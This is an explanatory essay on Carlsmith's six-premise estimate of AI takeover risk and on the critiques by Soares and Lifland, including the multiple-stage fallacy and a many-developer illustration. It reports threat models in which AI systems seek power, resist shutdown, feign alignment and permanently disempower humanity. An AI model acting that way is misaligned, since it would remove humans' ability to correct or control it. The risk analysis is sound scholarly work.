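# Carlsmith's six-premise argument on power-seeking AI, rewritten as a list of successes that must all occur

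## The report's six premises, its 5% estimate and the reviews it received

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will end humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Much of the debate concerns power-seeking. Money, computing power, influence over people and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable system with goals its designers did not intend may have reason to seek them, and to work against anyone who tries to stop it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021), Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of such a disaster by 2070. He divided the worry into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the six numbers to get about 5%.

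Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, objected to dividing the risk this way in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021). The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a similar objection in October 2022. Both thought that listing what must go wrong lowers the probability estimate, and proposed asking instead what must go right for humanity to avoid catastrophe.

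### The systems and the kind of failure in question

Carlsmith considers only disasters caused by AI systems seeking power. He leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power or ruins the future without seeking power itself. He chose 2070 as the horizon because he and many of his readers, or their children, can expect to live to see whether the claims come true.

Carlsmith worries about systems with three properties, which he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. The first property is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy. The second is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness,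 which means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board.

Behaviour is misaligned when a system's designers did not intend it and the system's objectives cause it. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, but its objective may be exactly what its owners wanted. A misaligned system also need not seek power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends current to only one of the two towns it should supply. That could do serious harm, but the system does not try to gain influence or stop engineers from correcting it. A system is PS-misaligned ("PS" for power-seeking) if it is disposed to seek power over humans in ways its designers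 did not intend. The estimate depends on whether systems are *practically* PS-misaligned, meaning that they would seek power in this way on the inputs they will in fact receive. A system that would seize power only in a situation that never arises is practically aligned.

Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an "existential catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

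### Conditional probabilities, and claims with several parts

Suppose a traveller will catch an early flight only if she wakes on time, finds a taxi and clears security before the gate closes. "She catches the flight" is a conjunctive claim, meaning that it is true only if all its parts are true. "She misses the flight" is disjunctive, because any one failure makes it true. If each step has a 90% chance of success, her chance of catching the flight is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, and her chance of missing it is 27.1%.

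Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each later one is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The figure for security has to be the chance that she clears it in time given that she woke on time and found a taxi. That chance is higher than on an average morning because she has minutes to spare, so multiplying the average-morning figures would underestimate her chance of catching the flight.

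All six of Carlsmith's premises must hold for the catastrophe he describes to occur, and he estimates each premise's probability assuming that the earlier ones hold. His list is a failure list because its steps together bring about the disaster. A success list names things that must all happen for humanity to avoid it.

### The six premises

The table gives the premises in plain words, with Carlsmith's probabilities and the product after each step.

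| Step | Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed than to build practically PS-misaligned ones that are still at least superficially attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
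| 4 | Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for step 1 is a personal forecast that draws on Open Philanthropy's research into AI timelines, and Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own. He supports step 2 mainly by arguing that planning and strategic awareness are useful for work that people want done. He uses "incentives" broadly. For example, if people will pay for tables and the cheapest tables to make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a fire. The remaining 20% for step 2 covers a future in which collections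 of narrow, specialised systems do the valuable work and nobody needs APS systems for it.

Carlsmith had the most difficulty with step 3. He expects a fully PS-aligned system, one that would not seek power improperly on any physically possible input, to be very hard to build. But the premise concerns how hard it is to build a system that behaves well in practice compared with a dangerous one that people would still want to use. He thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many faults before release. However, a system might pretend to be better aligned than it is. Developers might also misjudge a very profitable product, or release it knowing the risk because a rival would otherwise release one first. He settled on an estimate of 40%.

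The trillion-dollar threshold in step 4 is a rough marker of scale. For comparison, Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion and cites an estimate of $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. He expects a good number of warning shots first, meaning serious AI failures that stop short of existential catastrophe and could prompt a response, so step 4 requires that people fail to respond to them well enough. He still gives it 65%, because the estimate is conditional on the earlier steps, in which dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and tempting to deploy. For step 5, he argues that a very costly accident is still far from the end of human control, and that people might or might not correct the problem in between. He admits he has thought little about step 6.

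Steps 3 and 5, each at 40%, lower the estimate the most. The other four steps multiply to about 32%, and including these two cuts that by a factor of more than six. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith about when AI will arrive and what people will want from it could still reach a very different total by disagreeing about how hard alignment is or how well societies recover.

The list was still in use in 2026, when David Thorstad, a philosopher who was one of the report's reviewers, called it a leading formulation of the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He cites a version that Carlsmith published in 2025. Thorstad states each premise without the condition that the earlier ones hold. This doesn't affect his own project, which is to dispute the reasoning behind particular premises, but anyone who wanted to multiply their probabilities would first have to restore the conditions.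 Thorstad also points out that leading arguments for steps 3 and 4 both appeal to the idea that power is useful to agents with many different goals. Anyone persuaded of step 3 for that reason should find step 4 easier to believe.

### How much weight Carlsmith put on the 5%

Carlsmith called his 5% estimate subjective and highly unstable, but he gave numbers because he thought phrases like "significant risk" would communicate even less. The premises are worded too loosely for a prediction market to settle. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

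He also regarded the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because the disaster could happen even if some of the six premises were false. People might build dangerous APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. To allow for such cases, he would add a percentage point or two, which gives 6% or 7%, though he described the size of the addition as unprincipled and well within the noise.

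When Carlsmith assigned low-end and high-end probabilities to the six premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The low-to-high range is so wide because errors compound when six numbers are multiplied. If all six premises had the same probability, 61% for each would give his 5% estimate, 86% would give 40%, and 32% would give 0.1%. Few people can say with confidence which of these probabilities best describes their view of a hard question about the next fifty years.

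Carlsmith had two further doubts about the argument. It seemed to him to describe a very specific way for the future to go, and he suspected that such visions generally turn out wrong. Also, most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. He says he tried, "hazily", to allow for both in his numbers.

### The versions in the appendix

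Carlsmith knew that a long chain of premises might distort an estimate. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to assign very high probabilities, in which case every extra premise lowers the final estimate. Critics call the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and arrives at a product that is too low. As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the argument three more times in an appendix.

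The first restatement has three premises:

- It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
- Practically PS-aligned systems are much more difficult to build than practically PS-misaligned ones that are at least superficially attractive to deploy (35%).
- Deployed systems of the misaligned kind disempower humans on a scale that constitutes an existential catastrophe (20%).

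The product is 4.55%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The second probability is lower than the 40% in the full list because this version does not assume strong incentives, and without them fewer dangerous systems would be attractive enough to deploy.

Carlsmith's three-premise version gave a slightly lower probability than the six-premise version, although it should have given a higher one if long lists lower estimates. The two figures are logically inconsistent, because the three premises hold in any future where all six do, and so must be at least as probable. The gap is small, and he rounds both figures to 5%. But their agreement is weak evidence that the method is sound, because he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions. He did not think the exercise did much to guard against bias, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

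The other two restatements are "positive" versions, one with three premises and one with six, which describe how humanity might be fine. The six-premise version turns each of the original steps into its denial and gives it the remaining probability:

- It won't be both possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (35%).
- If it is, there won't be strong incentives to build them (20%).
- If there are, practically PS-aligned systems won't be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy (60%).
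- If they are, APS systems won't meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways (35%).
- If they do, this power-seeking won't scale to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all humans (60%).
- If it does, that disempowerment won't be an existential catastrophe (5%).

Any one of these is enough to avoid the catastrophe. The first adds 35 percentage points to the probability of avoiding it. The second applies to the remaining 65% of cases and adds 13 more. Together, all the items on the list add up to 94.9%, which is 100% minus the 5.1% probability of catastrophe. The appendix therefore already contained a positively worded version of the argument, but one success was still enough, whereas Soares and Lifland wanted a list of things that must all go right. Carlsmith also thought it might be valuable to expand the argument into many more premises, to bring out requirements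 hidden inside the existing ones, but he did not attempt it.

### How the reviews came about

Open Philanthropy sent the draft out for comment. Some reviewers were known to hold well-developed views that were more optimistic or more pessimistic than the report's. Others were thoughtful readers from different backgrounds, and a few were found through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Their arguments are useful, but because the reviewers were chosen this way, the average of their estimates is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

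Reviewers answered about twenty questions in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. They first summarised the argument and said whether they found the report clear and convincing. For each premise, they then read a short account of Carlsmith's reasoning, commented on it and gave a probability under a label such as TIMELINES or DISEMPOWERMENT. For each premise after the first, they were to assume that the earlier premises were true. A footnote explained these probabilities in terms of bets. Someone thinks an event is less than 10% likely if they would rather have a chance to win $10,000 by rolling a 1 on a ten-sided die than win $10,000 if the event occurs.

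Near the end of the form, reviewers saw Carlsmith's six numbers and their product. The next numerical question asked for the reviewers' own overall probability of catastrophe "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true". The order and wording affect what the answers can show, because reviewers gave their totals after seeing his, and anyone who expected disaster by another route could say so only in the comment boxes.

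Some reviewers who broadly accepted the project still found its division into premises awkward. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher whose answers multiplied to only 0.4%, had trouble judging premises 4 and 5 separately. He could not tell whether a trillion dollars of damage meant a financial crash, a pandemic, wrecked infrastructure or something else, and he thought these would require quite different degrees of misalignment. He would have preferred to skip premise 4 and estimate permanent disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that premise 4 was somewhat ambiguous.

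Carlsmith (2021) posted the first batch of reviews on 16 December 2021 in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with his replies to some of them. He added Lifland's review on 14 October 2022 and the philosopher Ben Levinstein's on 10 July 2023, bringing the public total to twelve, two of them anonymous. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

On 18 October 2023, Carlsmith added the results from 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. Open Philanthropy had recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for this work and for forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive and whether it will cause an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters answered almost the same survey as the earlier reviewers, with an added question about the multiple-stage fallacy. By then,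 Soares and Lifland had both argued publicly that the list of premises was structured wrongly.

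## Soares: survival needs several things to go right at once

Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 was at least 5%, but he thought it was far higher. His own answers to the three-premise version multiplied to about 77%. Soares spent most of his comments explaining why he expected AI to arrive sooner, and to be harder to control, than Carlsmith did. He then criticised the form of the argument, worrying that Carlsmith's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy" and that the total depended on Carlsmith's decision to split catastrophe, rather than survival, into steps that must all occur.

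### A forecast about Donald Trump

The multiple stage fallacy got its name from "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver, founder of FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. According to the wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's stages were the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of getting through each. Halving six times leaves 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

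Silver raised the figure slowly, from about 5% in September 2015, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, to 12% or 13% in early January, according to Fortune (2016). By late March Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination.

Trump's success does not prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, since things with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The wiki article identifies a more likely mistake in the last two stages. If Trump had a 50% chance at each stage given that he had passed the earlier ones, his chance in late March, with two stages left, should have been 25%. The market price implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a colleague of Soares, suspected that Silver had pictured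 the candidate of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, when he should have pictured one who had already won four times against expectations. In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, van Gelder (2016) similarly writes that someone who has passed five stages may well have much more than a 50% chance at the sixth.

Replacing Silver's last two figures with the market's 75% raises the product from 1.6% to 4.7%. Even that correction is generous, because by March traders knew much more about the race than the fact that Trump had passed four stages. The forum page *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver writing in May 2016 that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". With 75% for the last two stages together, a total of 10% to 15% requires an average of only 60% to 67% for each of the first four. Few people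 could say with confidence that 65% is a better estimate than 50% for a stage like "heightened scrutiny", but multiplying such differences over several stages produces a very different forecast.

Yudkowsky named the error and listed its causes in a post that the blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes at length in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016):

- People forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, or they adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.
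- People overlook other routes to the outcome, so some of the listed stages may be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, which left Silver's sixth stage with nothing to decide.
- People favour middling probabilities, even when readers supply the numbers themselves, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should estimate this way and called it "a doomed methodology". Kaufman disagreed. Yudkowsky had cited as an egregious example his estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman answered that he had made each figure conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he had wanted cryonics to come out as worthwhile. He added that people commonly predict conversion rates, such as the share of a website's visitors who buy something, by estimating each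 step and multiplying, which he thought worked much better than guessing the final rate directly. But he conceded that it is very hard to adjust one's beliefs to a surprise one has only imagined.

Two examples, one of them disputed, show how estimating in steps can mislead people, but they can't show that it usually does. Soares's complaint about Carlsmith relies mainly on the preference for middling probabilities.

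### What moderate doubt does to six steps

Soares observed that if someone gives every step in an argument about 50% in order to look reasonably uncertain, the product of n steps will be around 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about. Six steps give 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures, and Soares noted that it is close to their geometric mean (the square root of their product), 4.4%.

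The table shows how quickly the product falls for other levels of confidence.

| Probability given to every step | Three steps | Six steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 26.2% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 53.1% | 28.2% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 73.5% | 54.0% |

A person must average at least 89% per step to conclude from six steps that catastrophe is more likely than not. That looks overconfident, especially to someone who has read that events people call 90% certain often happen less than 90% of the time. So a careful person may give lower numbers and end up with an overall probability she would have rejected if asked for it directly.

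The match between 5% and the geometric mean is weak evidence that this happened to Carlsmith. His six probabilities ranged from 40% to 95%, so he wasn't writing down 50% each time. At 50% per step, the total from his short version would also have been eight times the total from his long one. It wasn't, but that may be because he tried to keep the two consistent.

Soares suggested that nobody should be able to lower a sound estimate just by splitting the argument into more steps. Carlsmith put his fifth premise, permanent disempowerment, at 40%. An estimator could split it into two questions, whether misaligned systems would defeat attempts to shut them down and, if so, whether they would take permanent control. The two answers should still multiply to 40%, as 50% and 80% do. If she answers 50% to both, the premise falls to 25% and Carlsmith's total drops from 5.1% to 3.2%, although she has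 learned nothing new about AI.

To avoid this, later probabilities have to become quite extreme once the earlier steps are taken as true, and Soares argued that they should. The future usually surprises people, so if it matches the first two steps on a list written decades earlier, the writer probably understood something important, and the remaining steps deserve less doubt than they did at the start. Soares suspected that he had failed to allow for this himself, since his quick answers multiplied to about 69% for the six-premise version, compared with 77% for the three-premise version. The lower figure isn't necessarily a mistake, because the longer list requires more things to go right, but he expected his later probabilities to rise if he thought about them further.

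### Why the "positive" version is no check

Soares was not reassured by the 95% chance of survival in Carlsmith's positive version, because in that version any one failed premise is enough for survival. If each premise has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of survival is 63/64 (98.4%) with six premises and 7/8 (87.5%) with three.

Those figures are 100% minus the 1.6% and 12.5% from the negative versions. If middling answers make catastrophe look too unlikely in the original list, the same answers will make survival look too likely by the same amount in the positive one. The two versions will therefore give matching results whether or not the numbers are biased.

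Soares acknowledged that Carlsmith might have meant the positive version only to counter the effects of wording, and Carlsmith confirmed that this was its main purpose. He thought some readers might consider scepticism virtuous and so give a low probability to any claim in front of them. Asking whether things will go *well* would lead these readers to doubt the optimistic claim instead. However, the restatement can't test whether the number of steps pushed the estimate down.

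### A list of what survival requires

A real test, Soares argued, would put the conjunction on the other side. He offered an example in which humanity reaches 2070 alive only if all three of these things are true:

- People have at least 20 years to prepare.
- The technical challenge of alignment turns out to be pretty easy.
- The research culture takes alignment seriously and does so competently.

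Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. The product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance that humanity does not make it. Soares stressed that these were not his numbers. He wanted to show what a positive argument looks like when several things have to go right together. (The 77.5% happens to be very close to his own 77%, but he reached his figure from Carlsmith's premises and drew no connection between the two.)

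Someone who chose these three probabilities would think that alignment will probably be easy, that researchers will probably be competent, and that there is an even chance of having enough time. Yet the probabilities imply a risk about fifteen times Carlsmith's.

Suppose she fills in both kinds of list and, being cautious, answers 50% for every item. A three-step list of failures gives her a 12.5% chance of catastrophe, and the three requirements give her a 12.5% chance of survival. If both lists cover the ways things could go, the two chances should add up to 100%, but hers add up to 25%. She has to revise something, and she wouldn't have noticed the problem from either list alone.

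Soares wanted Carlsmith to make this comparison. He thought it easy to reconcile a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a disjunctive account of survival, since each restates the other. In his view, the hard and useful task was to reconcile the conjunctive account of catastrophe with "a conjunctive account of survival". His demand is reasonable even if his three requirements are poorly chosen, but how much the comparison should change anyone's mind depends on whether survival strictly needs each item, which Carlsmith doubted.

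In reply to Carlsmith, Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others disjunctive. He claimed that the case for human survival is conjunctive, and that someone who treats it as disjunctive will overestimate the probability of survival unless they are unusually good at giving extreme conditional probabilities. So he also needed to give reasons, based on what he expected of AI and the people building it, for thinking that several things must go right and that each is likely to go wrong.

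### Why he expected each requirement to fail

Soares put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within about fifty years above 80%. Fifteen years before he wrote, he recalled, people had said AGI was distant because computers couldn't recognise images, play Go or StarCraft, or do simple programming. By 2021 computers could do nearly all of these things, and when he asked what obstacles remained, people gave vague answers. He thought a technology looks like this when it is close, though he admitted that one somewhat further off can look much the same. He would not have been shocked to learn that some group was on the brink of AGI, and he thought that news might come in two years or in 20.

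Carlsmith was less willing to infer that AGI was close from the lack of named obstacles. He replied that engineers can list the obstacles to very fast interstellar spacecraft because they understand the physics, whereas nobody understood intelligence well enough to know what the obstacles were. Most of the survival probability in Soares's estimate came from the possibility that humanity has more time than he expected, and he would have given much better odds if AGI arrived only after 2070.

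His view of alignment was less extreme than his total suggests. He expected it to be too hard to solve between the first team building a sufficiently capable AGI and somebody deploying a dangerous one, but he didn't expect it to be the hardest technical problem people had ever faced. He expected that period to be short because AI's effects may not grow smoothly even if its abilities do. A system that gets 90% of the way to designing working nanomachines does not get machines with 90% of the effect. If AI passes quickly from being unable to do enormous harm to being able to kill everyone, researchers will have few chances to study failures that are serious enough to be informative but still survivable.

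Soares likened the hope that alignment would be easy enough to solve at the last minute to "maybe my code won't have bugs". He also pointed out that evolution selected humans very strongly for reproduction, yet humans invented condoms. Carlsmith thought this was weak evidence about engineers who know that a system's goals may diverge from what they intended and are actively trying to prevent it. He also expected years of work with increasingly capable systems, during which developers could deploy them in limited settings, see what went wrong and withdraw them. Their disagreement is therefore largely about how abruptly dangerous abilities appear. One commenter on the exchange took the worries about alignment seriously, but thought that intuitions, toy models and analogies with evolution could not justify near-certainty about systems that nobody yet knew how to build.

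Soares was most pessimistic about how developers would behave. He imagined a company that finds its system drawing up plans to kill all humans and retrains it until the plans no longer appear. Safety researchers warn that the training has only hidden the problem, but the company goes ahead anyway. In another example, the people who can see that a system is misaligned have too little standing in the organisation to stop it. In a third, a government already has a copy of the code and is using it recklessly, so the developers decide that releasing their own version is less dangerous. They may be right about that and still be deploying a system they know to be unsafe.

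He expected the period to resemble *Catch-22*, Joseph Heller's novel about the absurdity of military life, more than *Saving Private Ryan*, a film in which soldiers carry out a clear mission with courage. His main evidence was the response to Covid-19. Governments had not stopped gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, even though, in his view, it had little benefit and only a handful of academics defended it. He expected AI to be much harder to restrain because it would have visible benefits and enormous business interests behind it.

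Carlsmith found the comparison with gain-of-function research fairly compelling. But he thought the head of a leading AI company who saw a literal plan to kill everyone would do much more than order some retraining. He added that public overreaction can sometimes help, as when people turn against a strange new technology after small accidents. Neither he nor Soares had direct evidence about how AI companies would act in such a crisis, and both were extrapolating from institutions they thought were similar.

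### The longer list of July 2022

Soares expanded the argument in a post titled *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, published on 27 July 2022. In his view, most possible futures end in ruin, by many different routes, and only a narrow path avoids it. Ruin is "disjunctive" because any one of these routes leads to it, which makes survival conjunctive, meaning that several things must all go right. Some people had understood him to think the opposite, that ruin was a small target humanity would somehow hit. He put the chance of ruin above 90% "in our lifetimes", a less precise time frame than Carlsmith's 2070.

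The three requirements of 2021 became sixteen main items in three groups. The first group concerns the state of the world. There has to be some way of using AGI that prevents others from destroying the world with it, a leading organisation has to know and accept that strategy and have enough time to carry it out, and governments must not interfere. The second concerns technical work. For example, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they must do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The third concerns the organisation that builds AGI. Its managers have to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under intense pressure, and its staff have to avoid splitting into rival groups or leaking the technology.

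Soares attached no probabilities to the items. If each independently had a 90% chance, all sixteen would go right only 18.5% of the time, and at 50% each the chance would be about 1 in 65,000. He saw that readers might accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and he conceded that multiplying separate estimates would make survival look too unlikely, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one requirement is more likely to meet the others. He therefore accepted that, however many items he added, his estimate of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about how competent humanity would be, which he thought was small.

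Given that concession, the figure of more than 90% rests mostly on one judgement, that humanity will not handle AGI much more competently than it has handled other things, rather than on the length of the list. The sixteen items show how many ways incompetence could be fatal. Soares also accepted that some items could substitute for others. For instance, very good technical solutions might make up for a badly run organisation, and humanity might avoid the alignment problem if researchers learned to emulate human brains before anyone built AGI.

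Soares's sixteen items also leave out a possibility that Carlsmith's list includes, which is that people contain a misaligned AGI after it is deployed. Carlsmith's fifth premise leaves a 60% chance of that. Anyone who agrees with him on this would have to add that route to survival before using Soares's list to estimate the risk.

Other writers have argued that this kind of pessimism is itself fallacious. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which a long list of ways for something to happen makes it seem too likely. In *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI systems become stronger than humans, and that developers won't get them all right on the first critical try. Simplicia objects that 24 requirements at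 95% each would give only a 29% chance of success if they were independent. To be 90% confident overall, a person would have to give each one 99.6%, which almost nobody would dare to do. She gives the example of programs that generate pictures. Someone could have argued that these programs would have to learn hands, birds, colours and composition separately and would surely fail at one of them, yet they work, because learning one is not independent of learning the rest.

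A commenter below the dialogue defends multiplying the probabilities. The commenter argues that the mistakes are treating optional stages as required and forgetting what we would have learned from the earlier stages. By that standard, Soares would need to explain why 15 years of preparation could not be enough, and his 60% for a competent research culture should assume a world that has had two decades to prepare and found alignment fairly easy.

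## Lifland: reaching a safe state when many developers are at work

Eli Lifland reached a complaint much like Soares's after studying Carlsmith's report with a fellow forecaster, Misha Yagudin. In an interview with Ozzie Gooen, *Eli Lifland on navigating the AI alignment landscape* (2023), he says they discussed it for about an hour and a half, three or four times a week, for perhaps six weeks, and then turned to the earlier reviews. He counted Soares's among the three most helpful, so his own review is not independent evidence that the six premises mislead people. But Lifland gave a reason Soares had not stressed, that many different developers may be able to build dangerous systems.

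### Win conditions

Lifland wrote that people who play strategy board games often think in terms of "win conditions", which are positions, such as holding a particular set of cards, from which a player feels confident of winning even though the game is far from over. He thought people should often reason about AI in the same way, by asking how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely and remains so. Carlsmith's premises focus instead on a catastrophe and how to avoid it.

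Lifland's ultimate goal is a state in which some number of aligned APS systems fill the universe with value and there is almost no chance that anyone will create misaligned ones that disrupt this. Since that is a long way off, he also gave an example of an intermediate state, which he had discussed with Carlsmith. In it, the major developers agree to slow down, and aligned AI systems that fall short of the APS definition watch for dangerous APS systems and stop them from emerging. Researchers also do a great deal of alignment work, using those weaker systems or emulations of human brains.

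Avoiding catastrophe for a while is easier than reaching a safe state. If nobody can build an APS system by 2070, humanity has avoided the disaster Carlsmith describes. By Lifland's standard, humanity would not yet be safe, because somebody might build one in 2071. This isn't a mistake by Carlsmith, who asked about a fixed period, but his 5% doesn't measure how likely humanity is to be safe in the long run.

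### Why readers might guess too low

Lifland accepted that thinking about how to avoid catastrophe "should technically be fine", but he worried about its effect on people's estimates. Humanity is safe only if *no* developer deploys a system that would disempower it, including developers who start later, know less or care less. Lifland thought it very hard to give this enough weight by intuition. Readers of the six premises tend to picture a particular AI system, or set of systems, and ask how likely it is to disempower humanity. They may then decide that a competent developer would probably notice the danger in time.

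This gave more weight to Soares's point that people are reluctant to assign very high probabilities. If newcomers can easily build dangerous systems, and it is hard to reach a state where they can't, some of Carlsmith's premises may warrant very high probabilities, even if those seem strange to a reader who has been picturing one careful company.

### An illustration with 20 developers

As an illustration with invented numbers, not Lifland's, suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of a disastrous deployment, meaning one that leads to catastrophe unless something else stops it. If these chances are independent, the probability that no developer has a disastrous deployment is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the probability that at least one does is about 64%. To raise the 36% to 90%, each developer would have to cut its risk to about 0.5%.

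The example also shows how a moderate estimate for each developer can imply an extreme estimate for the world. If each of 20 independent developers has a 15% chance of failing, the probability that at least one fails is 96%. Someone who finds 15% reasonable for a single company might consider 96% wildly overconfident, even though it follows from the 15% estimate when there are 20 independent developers.

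Changing the assumption of independence, or adding some protection against failures, makes a large difference:

| Assumption about the 20 developers | Chance that no catastrophe follows |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 5% risk | 36% |
| Competition doubles each independent risk to 10% | 12% |
| An even chance that all have a 1% risk or all have a 9% risk | 48% |
| All succeed or fail together, with a 5% risk | 95% |
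| After five have deployed, a safe system stops every later failure | 77% |
| From the start, safe systems stop nine failures in ten | 90% |

Real developers face the same technical problem, so their risks would probably be linked. Carlsmith points out that if it is easy to make systems behave safely in practice, every developer benefits. In the third row of the table, alignment is either fairly easy for all 20 developers or fairly hard for all of them. The average risk is still 5%, but the failures are concentrated in the hard case, so the chance of no failures rises to 48%. If every developer depends entirely on the same method, the group is as safe as a single developer. But if a shared method fails, it fails for everyone who uses it, and there may be no safe system left to restrain the others.

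Competition links developers in a more harmful way, because a company that cuts its safety work to stay ahead pressures its rivals to do the same. Their cuts then push the first company to take still more risk. Carlsmith describes this loop but doubts that it is inevitable. He observes that drug companies also gain from being first to market without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces prevent one.

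If one safe system can police the rest, later developers no longer have to avoid disaster unaided. In the table's fifth row, only the first five developers must do so. Such a win condition could save humanity even if a long series of unaided attempts would almost certainly end in disaster. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on how many developers could cause a disaster before someone can restrain the others, and on whether the restraint would work against a system more capable than the one doing the policing.

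### What the premises already count

Carlsmith's premises do formally allow for many developers. The fourth is that "some" deployed APS systems will seek power in damaging ways, with the damage totaled across systems. The fifth concerns power-seeking that disempowers humanity "in aggregate". Anyone who judges these premises as worded has to consider every developer, including the least careful.

Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise is close to the 64% chance of at least one failure in the illustration. With 20 independent developers, it corresponds to a risk of about 5.1% each, so it isn't obvious that he was picturing a single system and forgot the rest. But the fourth premise takes the first three as given, and in that case 5% per developer may be too low an estimate. Lifland gave the premise 90%, which corresponds to about 11% each.

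In his report, Carlsmith also expects that once a few developers can build APS systems, more and more will become able to do so unless somebody actively prevents it. Some will be overconfident about their systems, some will accept more risk for profit or power, and some will escape the rules that bind others. Those who spend less on alignment may also improve their systems faster, which could leave the least cautious developers with the most powerful AI. But he adds that money and talent may also tend to go to more responsible developers.

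Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change, where many emitters each contribute a little to a harm that none of them bears in full. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote. One of the report's anonymous reviewers found the comparison misleading because many more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the illustration's figure of 20 developers. With five developers, each with a 5% chance of failing, the chance that none fails is 77% even without any policing.

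A larger number of developers might even help, if some of their systems can detect or contain the dangerous ones. Carlsmith expects a world with APS systems to have much better defences than the world of 2021, partly thanks to AI. Misaligned systems might also have to compete with one another, though they could cooperate instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the more optimistic reviewers, thought people could correct failures fairly easily in a world with several comparable powers, unless AI's abilities rose explosively or many systems at once kept up a long deception. Carlsmith was less reassured. He thought humanity's position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and also drove most economic and scientific growth.

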